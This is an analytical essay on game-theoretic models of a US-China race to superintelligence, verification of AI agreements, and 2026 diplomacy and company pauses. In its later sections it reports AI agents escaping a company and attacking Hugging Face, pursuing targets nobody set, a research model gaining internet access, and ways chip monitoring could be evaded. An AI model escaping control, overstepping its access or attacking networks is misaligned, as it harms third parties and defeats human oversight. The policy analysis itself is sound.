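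Countries that can react to each other can also use a strategy called a grim trigger, in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Ignoring interim returns, a country that cheats benefits only if AGI arrives in the one round before its rival responds. Restraint is then the better choice if *c* is above 1.2 × (1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.9, the threshold is 0.12, a tenth of the threshold in the one-round game.

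That result requires each country to notice cheating within a round. If it takes a year to notice, a round lasts a year, and in an intelligence explosion the race might be over by then. In that case the threshold would rise back towards 1.2, so people who expect a fast explosion have reason to doubt that threats of retaliation would deter rivals from cheating.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

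*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, lets one country start ahead, whereas the countries in RAND's model start level. Each country either pauses to make its superintelligence completely safe or races. Its safety level *s* is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Racing also gives a country a 0.15-point capability boost over a rival that pauses.

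A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. The number σ measures technological uncertainty, and when it is low, the more capable state is almost sure to win. If both states follow the same policy, one that is ∆ points ahead wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−∆/σ)).

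Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning in that case. A state does better to pause in response to a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1−*s*)/σ)) × *Q* − 1,

and in response to a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^((1−*s*)/σ) − 1) × *Q* − 1.

These conditions produce four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, in Safe Harmony both pause, and in Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races. The fourth, Trust, is a coordination game. The table gives the thresholds when σ is 0.2.

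| Leader's advantage | *W* | Both race if *C* is below | Between the two thresholds | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.76 | Trust decides | 2.16 |
| None | 0.7 | 0.23 | Trust decides | 1.22 |
| 0.2 points | 1 | 0.70 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 1.57 |
| 0.2 points | 0.7 | 0.19 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.80 |

In an even contest with *W* at 1, each state wins half the time if both pause. A state that races alone wins 68 per cent of the time, but 15 per cent of those wins end in disaster. If the harm from a disaster is set at 0.76, racing and pausing work out equally well for a state whose rival pauses. Above 2.16, a state pauses even if its rival is racing, because racing too would raise the total risk of disaster from 10 to 15 per cent.

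Now suppose one state is 0.2 points ahead and *C* is 1. If both pause, the laggard wins only 27 per cent of the time. Racing alone raises its chance to 44 per cent and its average payoff from 0.27 to 0.31. The laggard risks little by racing, because a disaster would mostly destroy a victory that would have gone to the leader. If the leader raced too, it would restore its original odds, but its average payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.47 because it would risk disaster in the many races it wins.

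This gives Aschenbrenner some support. With a lead of 0.6 points, the laggard would still race, but it would win less than 10 per cent of the time, and the overall risk of disaster would fall from about 7 per cent to 1.4 per cent. The leader could pause safely. But the model starts with the lead already in place, so it doesn't show that trying to build a lead is wise when the rival can respond.

Greater certainty about who will win makes racing more attractive. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in an even contest with *W* at 1, the two thresholds rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.59 and 8.86.

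Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They point to a 2023 open letter that called for a pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that leaders consider a disaster worse than losing to a rival, and the thresholds depend on that comparison.

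### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue, without such estimates, that a race is self-defeating if two beliefs that advocates of racing already hold are true. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

Rivals who held these beliefs would have reason to go to war to stop the project. An AI that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Such an advantage would probably require a sudden leap in ability, and fast improvement makes loss of control more likely. Methods for controlling today's AI may fail on a far more capable successor, and developers would have little time to invent new ones.

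Even if the developers kept control of the AI, a few people would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this could end American democracy, especially after a hasty, secretive race. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator gaining the same kind of power, but hopes that the American constitutional tradition would restrain its use at home.

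They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if a state thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same.

Suppose a bid for superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of causing a war, a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control and a 10 per cent chance of destroying the country's political system, all independent of one another. It then has about a 73 per cent chance of success. Racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if failure is less than 2.7 times as bad as success is good. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely will doubt those numbers. If its chance is 1 per cent, the limit rises to about four, and if all three chances are 1 per cent, it rises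 to about 33.

A sceptic about loss of control still needs a reason to dismiss the other two dangers, an attack by a rival and the concentration of power. Some would say that a rival may be too afraid of nuclear retaliation to attack, and that a ruling party may welcome the concentration of power. The argument against racing is strongest for a government that wants only to survive, because it gains nothing by dominating a rival that poses no threat. A government that wants to dominate, or expects enormous wealth, has possible gains to weigh against the risk.

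The sceptic has a better reply if the rival might not hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's earlier example, the United States built superintelligence because it feared that China otherwise would. If the United States put its own risk of losing control at 1 per cent instead of 10, it would build superintelligence unless it thought the chance of China building it was below 1 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent risk of war would raise that threshold to about 11 per cent. The argument therefore shows that both countries would be better off if neither raced, but not that either should stop alone.

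### How bad would a disaster have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. The winner gains *G* if its AI is safe, but with probability *q* it loses control and everyone loses *D*. A side that races alone gets (1 − *q*)*G* − *qD* on average, so racing alone pays only if

*q* < *G*/(*G* + *D*).

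The essay is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if someone else does, but that superintelligence takes effect as soon as it exists. A country that held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. By the formula, the threshold is 50 per cent if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

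The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, because a side that races alone cannot lose. The essay correctly infers that fear of losing never turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, but the same fear means a side needs more trust in its rival before holding back. Suppose *q* is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a side should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71 per cent confident. Ash's worry is therefore relevant even where the conclusion is wrong.

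At a 15 per cent risk of disaster, the essay's formula makes the race a prisoner's dilemma unless a disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues find that two equal rivals can both hold back once a disaster is 0.76 times as bad as winning is good. Much of the difference arises because holding back in the essay means that nobody builds superintelligence, so both rivals give up the prize. In the other model, a pause only delays superintelligence until it is safe, and each state still has an even chance of being first. A government that rejects a permanent ban might accept such a delay.

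The simplest model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for RAND, is less hopeful. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, and each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and AI that pursues the wrong goals. A 2 per cent risk of catastrophe in each round, which may seem tolerable, compounds to 33 per cent over 20 rounds.

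Repetition made restraint easier in the model by Abraham and colleagues but harder in Root's. This may be because Root's countries can damage each other while they wait, whereas those in the earlier model can only change their own pace.

### Optimists, companies and elections

These models mostly assume that both sides agree about the danger. If they disagree, one government that thinks the danger is low is enough to start a race. In RAND's example, suppose one government thinks *c* is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 3. The first accelerates whatever its rival does, since 0.5 is below the threshold of 1.2. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it accelerates too because it expects to suffer the cost anyway.

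In the model by Roussel and colleagues, an equally worried government might stay out of the race. With *W* at 1 and no gap between the states, a government that thought *C* was 3 would pause even if its rival were racing. The two models imply different choices for a cautious government because only the Roussel model includes the extra danger from a second racer.

Governments can also disagree about how likely a disaster is, so two of them could reason correctly from their own beliefs and make different choices. Suppose one expects the usual boost from racing but puts the risk at 1 per cent instead of 15. In an even contest against a rival that pauses, it would race unless a disaster was about 25 times as bad as a safe win was good. Its rival, using the 15 per cent figure, might pause if a disaster was only 0.76 times as bad as a safe win was good.

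More players make restraint harder. If five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. A government can reduce the number of players by ordering the companies on its territory to stop, but two governments that agreed to hold back would still have to worry about everyone else. The race also might not end with the first winner. Roussel and colleagues note that a loser could still build its own superintelligence and lose control of it.

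The people within a country may also have different interests in a race. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party has to win an election every four years, so it may care more about a success before the vote than a disaster after it. Company heads can become rich from a race that is bad for their country. One reader of the essay on the prisoner's dilemma added that superintelligence might save a leader from ageing and death, a personal reason to hurry that models of national interest leave out. Voters may favour caution. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

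### Riding out the transition

Most of these models offer a choice between going faster and holding back. Frelinger and Mueller propose a different basis for American policy, which they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and disruption, and develop ways to counter the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. It wouldn't try to win the race or slow anyone down. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, and to leave later governments as many options as possible.

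In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, good defences reduce *W*, because the side that comes second keeps more of what it has. In an even contest, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduced the cost at which restraint becomes possible from 0.76 to 0.23. With a gap of 0.2 points, the same change reduced the cost at which the laggard stops racing from 1.57 to 0.80. Rideout could therefore make a race less tempting without requiring anyone to slow down. The United States could also start it alone, whereas the plan Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium needs promises from both governments.

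A country might even gain an edge by preparing well for AI accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects such accidents to become normal and argues that small advantages in coping with them could compound. If better preparation added one percentage point to a country's annual growth, its economy would be about 22 per cent larger after 20 years than it would otherwise be.

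But Rideout does little to prevent a developer from losing control of its own AI, because competition still sets the pace of research. It also depends on defences keeping up with new weapons. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage within months, there would be no time to build those defences. The strategy suits a government that expects AI to improve over many years, or one that doesn't know what to expect and wants protection that is useful in most cases. A government that was sure an intelligence explosion was close would still have to decide whether to race.

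## Can rivals agree to hold back, and check that the other does?

Two governments that preferred restraint would still need an agreement each could trust the other to keep. They would have to define what they were limiting precisely enough to recognise a violation, and each would need to catch the other cheating before it had a winning lead. Each would also have to gain more by complying than by cheating, since no court can force the United States or China to keep a treaty.

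### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Suppose two equally strong rivals have agreed to hold back, which is worth 6 to each of them. Winning a race is worth 10 and losing is worth 0, but any race also lowers each side's payoff by 2 on average because it could end in war or loss of control. If they raced openly, each would win half the time and get 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3, so both prefer the agreement.

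If one of them starts racing in secret, its chance of winning rises by five percentage points for each month before its rival notices and joins in.

| Months before the rival notices | Cheater's chance of winning | Cheater's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 65% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 80% | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 95% | 7.5 | −1.5 |

Complying is worth 6, so cheating is the better choice only if it stays hidden for more than six months. Faster detection makes the agreement safer by shrinking the cheater's head start, even if nobody punishes the cheater. But if an intelligence explosion made each month of hidden cheating worth 20 percentage points instead of five, cheating would become the better choice after about six weeks.

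Aarne and Petrie (2025) modelled agreements like this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They concluded that the agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though their model allows only all-or-nothing actions and outcomes.

An agreement is harder to sustain if one side is behind. Suppose that side would win an open race only 30 per cent of the time, so that racing is worth 1 to it. If an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place is worth 2 to it, it gains by cheating once it can hide the cheating for more than two months. If the agreement were worth 4, it would gain only if it could hide the cheating for more than six months.

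Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. That threat might persuade China to sign, but it would have to stay in force afterwards to prevent cheating.

### Four ways to check

Governments could count chips, watch data centres from outside, send inspectors, or require chips that report how their owners use them.

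| Method | What it can show | How to evade it | Secrets it exposes | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much AI a country could train and run | Smuggling, secret factories, undeclared stockpiles | Size and location of computing sites | Sales and export records exist, but no international register |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how busy they are | Many small sites, disguised buildings, private generators | Little that spies can't already see | Yes |
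| Inspections | What a company is training and how carefully | Undeclared sites, mislabelled work | Research methods, perhaps model weights | At some American companies, but not between rival countries |
| Chips that report their use | What a particular chip has done | Tampering, or chips without the mechanism | Possibly only whether the owner complied | Only some components |

A chip count works best if it starts at the factory, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. But Chinese companies have already obtained chips in secret, so inspectors would start without knowing how many chips those companies had.

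Power use shows that a data centre is busy, but not what it is doing. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A government that relied on satellites would therefore have to limit all large data centres or accept that it couldn't tell legal from illegal work.

Inspectors could tell whether a rival is holding back. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they measure how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. But thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, to protect their intellectual property, AI companies have not given even friendly evaluators the full access they promised. An American company would have far more reason to refuse that access to a Chinese inspector.

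#### Chips that report their use

Special hardware might let a government check that a data centre had complied with agreed rules without seeing its research. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each AI chip comes with a second processor, which they call a guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove what the AI chip had done, or block work that broke the rules.

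Both sides would have to trust the hardware, but each would worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs didn't match. The extra processor might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the device's cost.

Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheater slipped *n* altered devices into production, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices and over 99 per cent for 5,000. Sampling is therefore good at catching preparations for a large training run but bad at catching small violations, and a thief might need only one altered device to copy a powerful model out of the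 monitored system.

Hardware that can block forbidden work also gives power to whoever controls it. If one bloc found a way to misuse the controls, it could switch off the other's chips. A state that feared domination might therefore accept hardware that monitors how its chips are used but refuse hardware that can block their use.

Aarne and Petrie think governments could expand a basic system fairly quickly but would need more time to make it highly reliable. Companies already sell chips with security modules, but most of these modules are designed to resist commercial threats rather than a hostile state. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification now so that the technology is available if governments decide to negotiate.

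### What should an agreement limit?

The simplest rule would cap the compute used to train a model, because compute is easier to check than ability. Better algorithms weaken the cap, since they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were already trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At the sixfold pace, that change would make up for only 15 months of progress.

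backslashN (2026), writing in the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on checking compute. If small, unmonitored sites can train dangerous models, a pause can't last as long before a secret project catches up. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models might not include the strongest ones, and guessed that even with the newest methods, a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations to train. On that view, a cap still works against the most capable models for now.

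OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the idea but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The figures for OpenAI's models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* show how much this omission matters. The capability score in those figures is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

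| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It could also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise scores. Kaplan prefers several measures together, including tests of finished models, outside auditors inside companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

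These measures track the danger more closely than a cap on compute does, but most of them require access to a company's models and records. Two governments that didn't trust each other could check a compute cap much more easily, because they could do it from outside.

Rivals might do better to limit the compute that companies use for research instead of the size of each training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same labour, halving research compute would slow progress by about 27 per cent, and cutting it by nine tenths would slow it by almost two thirds. Companies would also find it harder to get around this limit with better algorithms, because they need compute to find them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies use all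 their compute to serve customers during a temporary pause. Inspectors would then have to check that the companies weren't running research disguised as customer requests.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could pay the laggard to hold back, but *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why this may not work. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard can't threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

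Under one proposal, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it. Both sides also avoid paying for the same research twice, and the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested.

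In their model, when the rewards for being ahead are high, this bargain prevents a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is too large, the leader has nothing to fear from the laggard and no need to share, and if it is too small, the laggard has a good chance of winning, so a share of the leader's discoveries may not be enough to make it stop.

The bargain can work even if monitoring is imperfect. Stafford and Trager point out that a leader can probably hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it, which means losing revenue. An AI company that uses its best model for research can bear that loss more easily, because the hidden model still helps it build the next one.

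One precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though US protection of allies also explains some of that restraint. Critics of the treaty worry that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons. The problem would be worse with AI, because a better training method can improve both medical and hacking models. The safest things to share might be finished products, safety methods and access to models that run on the leader's own computers. But a laggard that received only these might lose the ability to rejoin the race, and that ability was supposed to deter the leader from breaking the agreement.

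After meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea of sharing, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and set up joint boards for trade and investment. Before their next summit, US and Chinese officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

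The September summit in Washington produced written commitments. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two texts use different terms because the White House follows Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "AI".

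Xi and Trump differed in their spoken remarks. Xi said at the White House that AI must stay "always under human control", while Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the talks, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, which is longer than most tests show.

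In November they met again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China repeated in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

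The written commitments on AI therefore cover talks, an incident channel and a general principle. They don't cap anything or provide for inspections. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an immediate warning could help China recognise that the attack was an accident. But the Chinese government might not believe the warning, because a government that had launched the attack on purpose would send the same one.

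### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

American companies have offered more than their government has. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted together on targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that a similar group of more capable agents might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

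The plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

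Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that later that month Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but that it is voluntary.

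Amodei wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips from China and preventing theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

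Amodei hopes this plan will gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but by most tests the whole American lead is shorter than that. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distilling American models, they would slow down when American companies did, and the United States could delay longer without losing its lead. Otherwise, it would need a much longer lead or China's cooperation.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows how a lead in AI models would become military domination, which also takes factories and engineers. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control yet treats Chinese AI as a tool that would obey the Chinese government. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could provoke a preventive attack.

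The charge of contradiction is only partly fair, since Amodei says Chinese projects could lose control of their AI too. The objection about China's reaction is more serious, because China can't tell whether Americans want a lead for safety or for dominance. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei's third step needs cooperation from the Chinese government, which the chip controls are meant to hold back.

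In November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gives principles for an American law, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi replies that Amodei should say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it, because fear of China is no argument against a pause that includes China.

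### Companies that stop alone

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for its competitors. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, August 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

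These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly to repair a specific fault, but they don't show that it would stop for months over a danger it couldn't fix quickly. OpenAI was still competing, and posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts five days after the second pause ended. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not want to coordinate.

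Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and it wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

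Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm the delay. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This disclosure is decent evidence that the company postponed something, but not that it is moving more slowly overall. ETV Bharat reported that METR was still measuring the speed-up in Anthropic's research when Amodei called for a slowdown.

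At the ordinary pace of progress, a company that pauses briefly falls only a little behind. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a company that loses 11 days of progress needs about 6 per cent more compute to match its rivals, and one that loses six weeks needs 23 per cent more. If its rivals' research were running ten times faster, a company that lost six weeks would need almost eight times as much compute to match them.
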